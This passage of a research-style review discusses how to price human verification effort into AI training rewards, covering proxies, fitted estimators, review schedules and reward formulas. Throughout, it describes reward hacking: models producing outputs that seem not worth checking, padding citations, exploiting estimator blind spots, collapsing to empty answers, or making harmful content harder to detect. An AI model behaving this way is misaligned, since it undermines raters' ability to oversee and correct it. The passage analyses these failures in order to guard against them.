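Here α measures how good the worker is at finding errors. Take a worker for whom doing the task costs 2.5. Correcting an error brings an expected gain of 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8, and the AI errs 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth K = 0.35 × 8 = 2.8. The worker chooses the depth at which a little more checking costs exactly as much as it brings in:

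s = √(K / 2α) − 1 / (2α), or zero if this is negative

| Skill at finding errors (α) | Depth the worker chooses | Errors caught | Depth needed to catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 6% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 58% | 0.5 |

Below α = 0.18, this worker accepts the AI's output unchecked. The model caps depth at 1, and workers in the first two rows would need more than that to catch half the errors, so they cannot do it.

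Huang and colleagues treat α as a trait of the worker, but the support an output offers should affect it too. Good quotations make errors easier to find, and a link to a long report makes them harder to find. If better support raises α from 0.2 to 0.5, the worker checks more than four times as deeply because checking has become more worthwhile, and a charge on observed time would rise. If worse support lowers α to 0.1, the worker stops checking and the charge disappears. A model trained with such a charge could therefore learn to produce outputs that seem pointless to check. The last column orders the cases correctly, so C should be the effort needed to reach a fixed rate of error detection.

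A worker can do the task alone, delegate it to an AI system without checking the output, or delegate it and check. Small differences in skill can abruptly change which of these a worker chooses. A better AI system can even lower the quality of the results, because workers who are poor at checking may stop doing the task themselves.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from a clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays with and without AI. With AI, the average time fell by about a third, but the share of fully correct readings fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. The difference is only two cases, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general. Under a charge based on observed time, the faster readings would still count as an improvement.

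They also consider paying workers for checking effort that the employer can observe, which makes more workers choose to check. A developer can combine this with a checking charge by paying raters for careful work and charging the model for the effort its outputs require.

### Checks during a long task

When an AI agent works for hours, the cost of checking also depends on when people look. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model an agent that builds something in T stages while a person reviews it at K of them. They choose the review stages that minimise:

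expected alignment loss + total inspection cost

Alignment loss is the squared gap between what the agent produced and what the person wanted. It grows with every stage since the last review. The effort of inspecting at stage s is λs, because a later review means reading more accumulated work.

If inspection carried no charge, the best schedule would space reviews almost evenly. When later reviews carry a higher charge, the best schedule starts early, and the gaps between reviews stay the same or widen. At a high enough λ, all K reviews move to the first K stages and the agent finishes the rest unsupervised. For example, suppose there are ten stages and three reviews, each review halves the error in the work it covers, and each unreviewed stage adds one unit of expected squared error. If λ is above 6, the best schedule puts the reviews at stages 1, 2 and 3.

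Luo and Ding tested several review schedules on ten web-page tasks. The same language model acted as the human reviewer and, in separate calls, scored the results out of 10. With reviews after sections 1, 3 and 6, the results scored 7.74 and the reviewer read 10 sections in total, counting repeats. With reviews after sections 1, 2 and 3, they scored 6.21 and the reviewer read 6. By the same calculation as for answers A and B, the extra reading is worthwhile as long as λ is below (7.74 − 6.21) / (10 − 6), or about 0.38 points per section. With reviews after sections 7, 8 and 9, the reviewer read 24 sections, but the results scored only 6.58. These figures illustrate the trade-off but don't measure human effort.

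In this model, a higher price reduces checking without making the work easier to check. A checking charge is meant to change the outputs, so developers should keep the number and timing of reviews fixed while they train with it. Otherwise, the total charge could fall simply because people have stopped checking.

### Stakes and the single price

An obvious objection to a single λ is that it treats a minute spent on a medical claim like a minute spent on trivia. The minute does cost the same, since a rater who spends it on one claim can't spend it on another. But a correct medical answer is worth more, and the score should reflect that. If k measures the stakes, the score becomes:

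kV − λC = k × (V − (λ / k) × C)

Multiplying the value by k has the same effect on the ranking as dividing the price by k. At λ = 0.30 and k = 1, answer A scores 0.45 and beats B, which scores 0.30. If the stakes were ten times as high (k = 10), A would score 5.85 and B 8.40, so B, the fuller answer, would be worth the longer check.

A false acceptance does more harm when the stakes are high, but that harm belongs in V, not in a higher price. If raters often skip long checks, the developer should lower the value of hard-to-check answers by the chance of a false acceptance times the damage it would do. Averages can hide this damage. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost comparison leaves out catastrophic mistakes, though experts who examined a sample of GPT-5's failures rated about 3% of them as catastrophic.

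Higher stakes also lead raters to check more carefully. In the delegation example, when the worker's loss from a wrong result rises from 6 to 20, the worker with α = 0.5 goes from a depth of 0.67 to the maximum of 1. A flat charge on observed time would therefore take points from medical answers because raters checked them carefully.

Separate budgets are another option. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives each budget its own multiplier and corrects for how often each budget comes up in training, so that rare ones still count. A developer could likewise reserve specialist minutes for medical questions and let the update rule set their price. The category should depend on the question and be fixed before the model answers, so that the model can't get a lower price by presenting a trivia answer as medical.

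## Estimating checking cost automatically during training

A training run produces far more outputs than people can time. Suppose a run has 500 steps, and at each step the model writes eight answers to each of 128 questions. At three minutes per check, timing all 512,000 answers would take 25,600 hours. The reward therefore needs an estimate of C that a computer can calculate. Developers can use a cost proxy, a quantity such as length that stands in for checking cost, or they can time a small share of the answers and fit a statistical model that predicts the rest.

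### Optimising directly for human response time

An early alternative to proxies came from Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. They worked with classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories such as edible and poisonous mushrooms. Most were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Lage and colleagues wanted trees that were accurate but also easy to follow, so they showed people a tree and the details of one case, and timed how long they took to work out its prediction. The score for each case was:

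score = cap − mean response time, or zero if the mean is above the cap

For example, if the cap is 60 seconds, a tree that people follow in 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes 70 seconds scores zero. Lage and colleagues averaged this score over a sample of cases.

They trained 500 trees for each of three datasets and considered only those above an accuracy threshold, such as 95% for the mushrooms and 80% for census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose among these trees by response time. The formula V − λC has no such threshold, so a large enough saving in time can make up for a less accurate answer.

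Testing hundreds of trees on people would have cost too much. Lage and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the response time for an untested tree from the times for similar trees, and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Trees counted as similar if they relied on the same features. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of:

predicted time − κ × uncertainty

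With κ set to 1, a tree's value is its predicted time minus the uncertainty, and lower values go first. A tree with a predicted time of 22 seconds and an uncertainty of 6 gets a value of 16, so it goes ahead of a tree with 20 seconds and an uncertainty of 2, which gets 18. The first tree has a longer predicted time but a better chance of turning out very fast. Each search needed ten user studies.

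Lage and colleagues also calculated four proxies for how hard a tree is to follow:

- the average number of steps from the top of the tree to a prediction
- the average number of different features along that path
- the total number of nodes (branching points and end points) in the tree
- the number of features used anywhere in the tree

In a simulation, one proxy was treated as the true measure of human effort, and the best model by that proxy was then ranked by each of the others. Some models that were best by the first proxy ranked far down by another, so a developer who picks the wrong proxy can miss the model whose outputs people would find easiest to check.

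They then ran a simulation comparing two imperfect ways to pick the best model. One calculated the wrong proxy on 1,000 cases, and the other used the right measure on only a few. The second could pick the best model more reliably on every dataset, although it needed more cases for neural networks than for trees. For a checking charge, this suggests that a few hundred careful timings may be more useful than the exact lengths of half a million answers.

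The simulation favored small samples, however, because its "right measure" was one of the four proxies. A computer calculates these without error for each case, whereas people's times vary widely. Lage and colleagues saw this variation in a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on another, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.3 seconds. A full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000, which they judged a poor use of money given the variation between people.

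For the main experiment they instead recruited machine learning researchers, seven for the census data and nine for the mushrooms, and had the same people test every tree in a search. Response times fell over the ten rounds to about the level of the best trees chosen by proxy, but the differences were not statistically significant. Practice probably explains little of the fall, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about 2 seconds faster. The mushroom search ended on trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths, while the census search ended on trees with the fewest features. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that no single proxy would have suited both datasets.

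The response times included those for wrong answers, so quick mistakes counted in a tree's favour. A charge on observed checking time would have the same problem. Quick mistakes did little harm here because people answered correctly more than 85% of the time.

### What a model can do to each proxy

The proxies for the effort of checking an AI answer measure different parts of the work, and a model can lower each one without making the answer easier to check.

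| Proxy | Part of the work it captures | How a model can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Reading the answer | Use denser wording, or replace a quotation with a link |
| Number of citations | Opening sources | Leave claims uncited, or cite one long document for everything |
| Distance from claim to evidence | Searching within a source | Cite a nearby fragment that does not establish the claim |
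| Predicted reading time | Reading, including hard wording | Use easy words and leave out the support |
| Estimator fitted to checking times | Whatever made the timed checks long | Write kinds of answers that were rare in the timed sample |

Later sections describe separate training experiments on two other stand-ins for human checking effort, the size of a code edit and a small AI model that attempts the check itself.

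Length is the easiest proxy to calculate. But Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief AI response can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. Answer C about the bus lanes, a short summary with a link, would do well under a charge on length.

A length charge can also change how a model writes. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a small open model, with and without a length penalty, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most sentences had a longer and a shorter form with the same meaning, such as with and without an optional "that". People tend to keep the "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. Without the penalty, repeated training runs showed no consistent preference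 for either form. With any penalty, the model chose the short form more than 98% of the time in the "that" constructions it was trained on, and it also dropped "that" from constructions it wasn't trained on.

The shorter sentences still counted as correct, so the task reward didn't reveal a problem. Clark and colleagues did not test whether readers found them harder, and one missing "that" matters little. But the model shortened its output by cutting optional words, which left the reader just as many claims to check.

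The effect of a length penalty can also change during training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), which studies penalties meant to shorten a model's reasoning, reports that shorter responses were at first more likely to be correct, so there was room to shorten the reasoning. It also reports that this link weakened as training continued, and that heavier penalties lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. A developer who tests a proxy only on the starting model would miss this change.

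Counting citations raises a different problem, because judges already react to them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices that researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions, controlling for length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with a more diverse set of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. An AI judge trained as a reward model penalised the number of citations much more heavily, by 12.8 points. A developer who used that judge and also charged for each citation would penalise the same citations twice.

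In *Search Arena* (2025), by contrast, users generally preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Neither study measured how long checking took, so neither shows how much work a citation adds.

Rewarding citations encourages padding. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes "citation hacking", in which a search agent cites every document it has retrieved to ensure that the list includes the necessary evidence. Its remedy is a separate penalty for citations that an AI model judges irrelevant. Deducting a fixed amount for each citation would also discourage padding, but it would penalise answer B for naming the three sources it needs.

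Distance from claim to evidence is closer to what a rater does. It can be measured as the amount of text a rater has to search between where a citation points and the passage that settles the claim. Guan's finding that raters worked fastest with the shortest citations supports this idea. However, forcing a model to cite precisely can scatter the evidence. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer questions about long documents and cite them in blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. With single-sentence blocks, statements that cited between 8 and 15 sentences pointed to about nine separate sentences on average, and an AI judge found only 30–39% of them relevant. A reader would have had about nine places to look up, most of them irrelevant, even though each citation was as short as possible.

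Blocks of four to eight sentences gave the best citation quality in 12 of 16 comparisons. Wang and colleagues did not measure human checking, and newer models may choose sentences better. Still, a distance proxy should add up the searching required for every citation, and a low total should favour an answer only if the cited text establishes the claim.

### Predicted reading time

Predicting how long people will take to read a text avoids some of the weaknesses of using its length to estimate checking effort. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, trained a language model on eye-tracking records, which show how long readers look at each word. On news articles not used in training, its estimate of the average time per word was off by 15 milliseconds, or about 8%. The error was similar on a separate collection of texts with different readers.

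They then asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles in its own words while keeping all the facts. It refused four. The other 496 pairs gave these averages:

| | Human article | AI rewrite | Average change within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 | −2.66% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.57% |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.19% |

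The rewrites used fewer words, but the words were longer and less common. A charge per word would have credited the AI with a 2.66% saving, more than twice the predicted saving in reading time. The articles the AI shortened most also tended to have the largest increases in time per word. This is only a correlation, and nobody had asked the model to be brief, but it suggests that a charge on length would overstate the saving most where the model cut most.

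These differences are small and come from a model's predictions. The gap of 3.5 milliseconds per word is much smaller than the model's typical error of 15 milliseconds. Averaging over 496 pairs reduces random errors but wouldn't remove a consistent error on AI prose. Such an error is possible because the model was trained on data from people reading newspaper articles, a novel and encyclopedia texts. Cekini and colleagues also used the rewrites exactly as the AI returned them, so omitted details may account for part of the shortening. They say that studies with human readers are still needed.

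Even a perfect prediction of reading time would cover only part of the checking time. If answer C were 60 words long, reading it at 233 milliseconds per word would take 14 seconds, while a sound check takes 6 minutes. The checker spends the rest of the time finding the right part of the report, reading it and comparing it with the summary. Developers could add the predicted reading time of the cited passages, but that would still leave out the time spent on searching and judgement.

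### Fitting an estimator to timed checks

A fitted estimator can include all of this work because it learns from how long whole checks took. Developers first collect timings with the protocol described earlier, using several answers per question and several versions of the model. They should also write some awkward answers, such as short ones that link to long reports, since training may lead the model towards these.

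The timings have to be measured rather than estimated. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a set of financial modelling tasks, expert estimates averaged 12.5 hours per task, but analysts took more than 18. Some of the extra time came from rules the analysts had to follow, and a developer estimating checking times could just as easily overlook such rules.

Elapsed time is also a poor substitute. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict review effort from what is known when a programmer or AI agent submits a code change. Their models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments, but only 12% of the variation in the time until the change was merged. That time includes waits for a free reviewer and for automated tests, and these waits depend little on how hard the code is to check.

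The next step is to fit a model that predicts the logarithm of checking time. Its inputs can be the proxies above, or a language model can read the question, the answer and the sources. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, show how a cheap signal can be converted into human time. They estimated the difficulty of tasks from which AI models had solved them, then used a benchmark of 170 tasks with known human completion times to fit a straight line:

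log(time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variation in log time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. Liu and colleagues could then estimate human times for other benchmarks without timing anyone. But these were times for doing tasks rather than checking answers, and the tasks ranged from single computer operations to AI research projects. Explaining most of the variation is easier across such a wide range than among several answers to the same question.

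Two corrections matter when fitting a model to checking times. First, when a rater approves a planted error, the developer can record the time as a minimum, because a sound check would probably have taken longer. Second, converting a predicted logarithm back into minutes gives roughly the median time, but a time budget depends on the mean, which a few very long checks raise. If the errors on the natural logarithmic scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean is e^(0.8²/2), or about 1.38, times the median.

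Developers then need to test the estimator on material unlike the data it was fitted to. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* shows how much the choice of test matters. Its model predicted which pull requests would be in the top fifth for reviews and comments. The scores below give the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen high-effort request above a randomly chosen request from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

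| | Later requests | Requests from unseen repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change only | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| All features | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Size alone did almost as well as the full model on later requests, but lost most of its advantage over guessing on unseen repositories. A developer of a checking charge should therefore hold out whole topics, so that answers about bus lanes, for example, don't appear in both the fitting data and the test. The developer should also hold out the newest version of the model. It is encouraging that the pull-request model still scored above 0.95 on coding agents it had not been fitted to, but nobody had trained those agents to lower its predictions.

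The test should also compare answers to the same question, because an estimator that has only learned which questions are hard can't rank those answers by the effort needed to check them.

### Re-timing answers as the model changes

An estimator that passes these tests can still fail once a model trains against it. Suppose the model can present equally valuable answers in a plain or a compressed style. Plain answers take 4 minutes to check, and the estimator predicts 4. Compressed answers take 6 minutes, but the estimator predicts 2 because the timed sample contained few of them. If the reward drops by 0.1 points per predicted minute, a compressed answer scores 0.2 points more than a plain one when it should score 0.2 less, so training makes compressed answers more common.

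| | Share of compressed answers | Average predicted cost | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 5% | 3.9 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| Later in training | 80% | 2.4 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

The training log would show checking cost falling by more than a third when it had actually risen by more than a third. The average error at the start was 0.2 minutes, which few tests would detect.

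To catch this, raters need to time their checks on a random sample of the current model's answers at regular intervals. Choosing the answers with the longest predicted checking times would miss the compressed ones, which the estimator wrongly rates as quick to check. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, 100 timed checks give the average error to within about 0.6 minutes, which is precise enough to detect the later gap of 3.2 minutes. At 5.6 minutes each, the 100 checks would take raters a little over nine hours.

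Using the same raters in every round avoids much of the variation that Lage and colleagues saw in their pilot. But these raters will get faster with practice, which could hide an increase in the effort needed to check the model's answers. Each round should therefore include some answers from the original model that the raters haven't seen. If the raters check these faster than they checked the original model's answers in earlier rounds, the developer can correct for the difference.

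When the average error passes a limit set in advance, developers should pause the run, add the new timings to the data and refit the estimator. The refitted version will have its own gaps, so raters have to keep re-timing. A penalty for drifting from the original model gives them more time to find those gaps. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, such a penalty made the shift towards shorter forms more gradual. The penalty would also slow any real improvement in how easily people can check the answers.

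## Writing the charge into the reward

Developers who have an estimate of C and a price λ must still decide how the charge enters the reward. Under plain subtraction, V − λC, a model can raise its score by giving answers that are easier to check but no better, or by giving no answer at all. Most of the evidence on the alternatives comes from penalties on the length of a model's output. The arithmetic is the same when C replaces length, but the effects may differ in size.

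The table compares five forms at a rate of 0.10 points per minute. It shows answers A and B about the bus lanes and two wrong outputs worth nothing, one that takes a quarter of a minute to check and one that takes 6 minutes.

| Form | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong, quick to check | Wrong, slow to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction: V − λC | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.025 | −0.60 |
| Charge only on correct outputs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
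| Free allowance of 1 minute, charge above it | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Product of value and cheapness: V / (1 + λC) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking by cost among correct answers | First | Second | Last | Last |

Plain subtraction deducts almost nothing from the quick wrong output, so that output can outscore a correct answer that takes a long time to check. The other forms give it zero or last place. But the product, the ranking and the charge only on correct outputs penalize the slow wrong output no more than the quick one, even though raters are more likely to miss the slow one's error. This matters little if developers only want shorter outputs, but it is a flaw in a charge meant to reflect checking effort.

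### Where answers A and B change places

Under plain subtraction, answer A scores 0.60 − 0.5λ and answer B scores 0.90 − 2λ, so they tie at λ = 0.20, as before. An empty answer scores zero whatever the value of λ.

| λ | Answer A | Answer B | Empty answer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0 | B |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | A and B tie |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 | A |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | A |
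| 1.30 | −0.05 | −1.70 | 0 | Empty |

An empty answer scores higher than a good one when λC exceeds V, which happens above λ = 0.45 for B and above λ = 1.20 for A. A value of λ that seems moderate for one question can therefore be too high for another. At λ = 0.30, an answer worth 0.90 that takes 4 minutes to check scores −0.30. If the question has no answer that is quicker to check, the model scores highest by leaving it blank.

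Leaving it blank can be right, because raters may have better uses for those 4 minutes. But it is a mistake if the charge per minute is too high or C is overestimated, and it can also stop a model from learning.

### Collapse to empty answers

Suppose a model attempts answers like B and succeeds with probability p. Every attempt takes 2 minutes to check, and a failed one is worth nothing. At λ = 0.10, the model's average score is 0.90p − 0.20, which is positive only if it succeeds more than 22% of the time. A model that succeeds 15% of the time scores better by not answering, but then it produces no successes to learn from. If the charge applies only to correct outputs, the average score is 0.70p, so attempting an answer scores better than not answering whenever p is above zero.

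In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) warn that a model penalized for each step of its output may stop early to limit the total penalty instead of solving the problem, and that small changes to this habit may not raise its score. The penalty also has to be large enough to influence the model without outweighing the reward for a correct answer. Fatemi and colleagues doubt that one penalty can suit all problems, since different problems need answers of different lengths. This is an argument rather than an experimental result.

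They did observe a collapse without any charge on length. When they trained a model on four problems it could not solve, its outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens (word fragments). Every answer received zero reward, so the main remaining influence was the penalty for drifting from the original model, which was probably lower for short outputs. A checking charge would also favor shorter outputs.

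A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can make the problem worse. The model writes several answers to a question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The size of the adjustment depends on how many standard deviations an answer's score is from that average.

For example, suppose four answers are all wrong and take 0, 2, 4 and 6 minutes to check, the first because it is empty. At λ = 0.10 they score 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, so the empty answer is 1.34 standard deviations above average. At λ = 0.001 the differences between scores are a hundred times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the empty answer is still 1.34 standard deviations above average. Lowering λ therefore doesn't reduce the empty answer's advantage on questions where the answers differ only in checking time.

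Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, show mathematically that subtracting a length penalty from the reward lets length influence training even when the task reward barely differs between answers. In their experiments, outputs quickly became shorter and performance fell sharply at every penalty size they tried.

The damage may take time to appear. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that proposes search queries. Under a fixed length penalty, the model temporarily made direct predictions with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, the model lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries tied to the input. A developer who stopped testing during the first phase could have mistaken the penalty for a success.

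One remedy is to penalise the model for not answering. In one of their training setups, Fatemi and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the required format and −1 for no answer in that format. A guess then scores higher than no answer, but raters get more wrong answers to check. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) instead describes a reward that subtracts a point for a wrong answer. Ignoring the length term, the average reward is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. If giving no answer scores zero, the model should therefore answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. This suits a checking charge better, because raters must fully check a wrong answer but spend no time on a missing one.

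### Charging only correct outputs

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula for charging for length, in which a correct output scores 1 minus a small charge and a wrong one scores zero. It also stresses that the charge has to stay small. If the charge λC exceeds the answer's value V, a correct answer scores below a wrong one, so developers need to cap the charge, for instance at half of V.

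Some rewards also favour short wrong answers. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) criticises the reward used for the Kimi-k1.5 language model because a model can exploit it by giving brief answers instead of correct ones. The paper reports that shortening only correct answers keeps accuracy higher.

This form works best when answers are simply right or wrong. When they can be partly right, developers have to choose the score at which the charge begins. Suppose a charge of 0.20 begins at 0.50. An answer that scores 0.49 keeps its full score, while a better one that scores 0.55 drops to 0.35, so the model can earn more reward by making its answer slightly worse. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds on chat tasks. All of them performed worse than training without a length penalty, and the outputs became shorter than the original model's.

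*ERR+* (2026) describes a compromise in which wrong outputs lose points for being longer than the group's average but gain none for being shorter. If C replaced length, a wrong answer whose error takes long to find would score below one whose error is obvious. But if every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO still favours the short ones, because the penalties on the long ones lower the group's average reward. Developers could avoid this by applying the charge only in groups with at least one correct answer.

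### Allowances and products

A free allowance lets answers use some checking time without a charge:

score = V − λ × max(0, C − F)

F is the allowance in minutes. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, describes a length penalty of this kind that applies when an output nears the maximum length. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes document pages, describes a penalty that stays at zero within an allowed length and then rises steadily. For short outputs, a multiplier reduces the credit for content instead, because a matching penalty could give an empty page a higher reward than a half-finished one.

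With an allowance of 1 minute, A and B tie at λ = 0.30 instead of 0.20. With 2 minutes, neither incurs a charge and B scores higher at any λ. An allowance leaves room for useful support without a charge, but it also removes the incentive to shorten a 50-second check to 10 seconds.

The allowance also has to suit the question. Li and colleagues compared fixed limits on output length for a small model. On hard competition problems, the model scored 41.0 with ordinary training, 34.8 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 32.5 with about 4,000. On an easier set, the scores were 87.2, 87.6 and 86.5. A fixed limit on checking time could likewise do most of its harm on questions whose answers need long support.

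Li and colleagues prefer a product. They divide the reward by a number that grows with the output's length relative to the group's average:

score = V / (1 + α × length / average length)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer worth zero earns zero however short it is, and a good answer always earns more than zero, so an empty answer can't beat it. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, training with the penalty raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 52.4% to 60.1% and cut its average output from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. Ordinary training reached 57.1% with 11,079 tokens. In a chat test, the penalty raised another model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in output length, while ordinary training reached 90.6 and doubled the length.

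These results are good evidence that a product can control length without a collapse, but developers still have to tune α. Li and colleagues used α = 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat, which is about 250 times smaller. When they raised α to 1 in mathematics, outputs became much shorter but accuracy improved less.

Higher stakes also affect a product differently from subtraction. With the simple form V / (1 + λC), answers A and B tie at λ = 0.40. If a medical question makes both answers ten times as valuable, both scores rise tenfold and the answers still tie. Subtraction would now favour the fuller answer, but with a product, developers have to lower λ themselves to get the same result.

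Another problem arises when V is negative. If a harmful answer has a V of −0.50 and takes 10 minutes to check, dividing by 1 + 0.10 × 10 raises its score to −0.25, so the model gains by making the harm harder to find. Developers can prevent this by keeping V at zero or above. Li and colleagues converted the rewards in their chat experiments to a scale from 0 to 1.

*HMPO* (2026) describes a stricter multiplicative reward that gives zero to correct answers that exceed a length budget. These answers then score no better than wrong ones, which is hard to justify when some questions have no short answer.

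### Ranking answers to the same question

A ranking compares only correct answers to the same question, so it doesn't penalise an answer because its question was hard. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the shortest correct answer the largest bonus and the longest the smallest, while wrong answers get no bonus. If the ranking used C instead of length, A would always rank above B, since both are correct and A is quicker to check. The ranking doesn't count the extra 0.30 that B is worth, so it suits answers that establish the same thing.

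Small differences can also have large effects. If three correct answers take 60, 61 and 62 seconds to check, the last one gets the smallest bonus, just as it would if it took an hour. Checking times vary by far more than a second for reasons unrelated to the answer. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a rule that measured length differences relative to their spread within the group. On easy problems the lengths were nearly equal, so tiny differences led to heavy penalties. On the easier test set, accuracy was 76.0% and 60.5% at two penalty strengths, compared with 87.2% with ordinary training.

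Grouping answers into broad bands by length or checking time reduces this problem. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) sorts correct answers into length bands, ranks the answers within each band by a reward model's preferences, and always puts wrong answers last. With three-minute bands of checking time, A and B would share a band, and B would rank above A if the reward model's preferences reflected its greater value.

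Comparing scores with the group's average can also turn a bonus for brevity into a penalty on correct answers. Vollmer (2026) describes in *Think Twice* a reward that gave a correct answer 1 point if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong answers got zero. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, six score 1 and six score 0.5, so the group's average is 9 / 16 = 0.56. The longer correct answers fall below that average, and training makes them less likely. If only 10 are correct, the average is 0.47, so the longer correct answers are above it and training makes them more likely. Vollmer proves that the longer correct answers are penalized once more than two thirds of the answers are correct.

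Vollmer's model improved from 35.86% to 43.94% on a set of graduate-level science questions, then fell to 34.34% as more groups passed that threshold. The proposed fix is to set any negative adjustment for a correct answer to zero. The timing supports Vollmer's explanation, but Vollmer did not retrain this model with the fix, so other changes during training may have contributed.

A smaller charge would not prevent this. Li and colleagues show that when every answer in a group is correct, the longest must score below the group's average unless all have the same length. A checking charge is meant to create some of this pressure, because the model should give whichever of two equally good answers is quicker to check. But the model may also learn to give short answers to questions where only a longer answer is right.

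Developers can also adjust the charge by question. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes a length penalty that applies only when enough of the group's answers are correct. The penalty averages zero across the correct answers, so the group's total reward can rise only through accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) charges for length only on questions where shorter answers are more often correct, and rewards length where longer answers are. If the charge is for human verification effort, dropping it on hard questions would make more sense than rewarding answers for taking longer to verify.

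### Charging for surplus evidence

Rewards for good support can encourage surplus evidence, which is cited material beyond what is needed to establish a claim. This gives a rater more to read. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning that cites patient records, one development run gave credit for every supported item. Outputs with ten or more duplicated items earned an average reward of 0.63, against 0.15 for those with fewer than three, because repeating a supported finding made the unsupported ones a smaller share of the total. The developers then gave credit only for the first citation of each finding.

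Charging for surplus evidence requires a way to tell which evidence is needed. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on AI systems for peer review, penalises outputs with more than 3.5 citations per source, but this ratio can miss irrelevant citations. The AI judge in *To Answer or to Abstain* compares the citations with a list of required evidence and grades redundancy and irrelevance from 0 to 3, though it can make mistakes.

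*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using a task that a program can score exactly. A security policy allows or blocks requests from an AI agent, and a model has to name the smallest set of facts that forces the decision. Each request has ten facts, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. In one example, the policy blocked an email because it contained credentials and was going to a public website. The tool, the destination and the credentials were enough to force the block. The user's two earlier violations looked suspicious but made no difference.

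A set of facts is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other facts take. It is minimal if removing any fact would make it insufficient. The model can't see the policy, but it has 30 turns to test how the policy would treat an altered request or check whether a set of facts is sufficient.

Arunkumar and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 148 examples solved by larger models. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

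first reward = 0.10 × answered + 0.05 × unforced + 0.25 × recall + 0.15 × precision + 0.25 × sufficient + 0.20 × exact − 0.01 × probes

"Answered", "unforced", "sufficient" and "exact" are each 1 or 0. "Unforced" means the model submitted its answer without a final prompt, and "exact" means it named a minimal set. Recall is the share of relevant facts the model cited, and precision is the share of cited facts that belong to at least one minimal set.

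After the first reward produced padding, they replaced it with this one:

corrected reward = 0.05 × answered + 0.05 × unforced + 0.10 × recall + 0.15 × precision + 0.15 × sufficient + 0.50 × exact − 0.05 × surplus − 0.005 × probes

Surplus is the number of cited facts minus the size of the smallest minimal set. For a request with a single minimal set of three facts, an unforced answer without probes scores as follows.

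| Facts cited | First reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The three needed facts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The three needed facts and one more | 0.763 | 0.413 |
| All ten facts | 0.695 | 0.045 |
| Two of the three needed facts | 0.467 | 0.367 |

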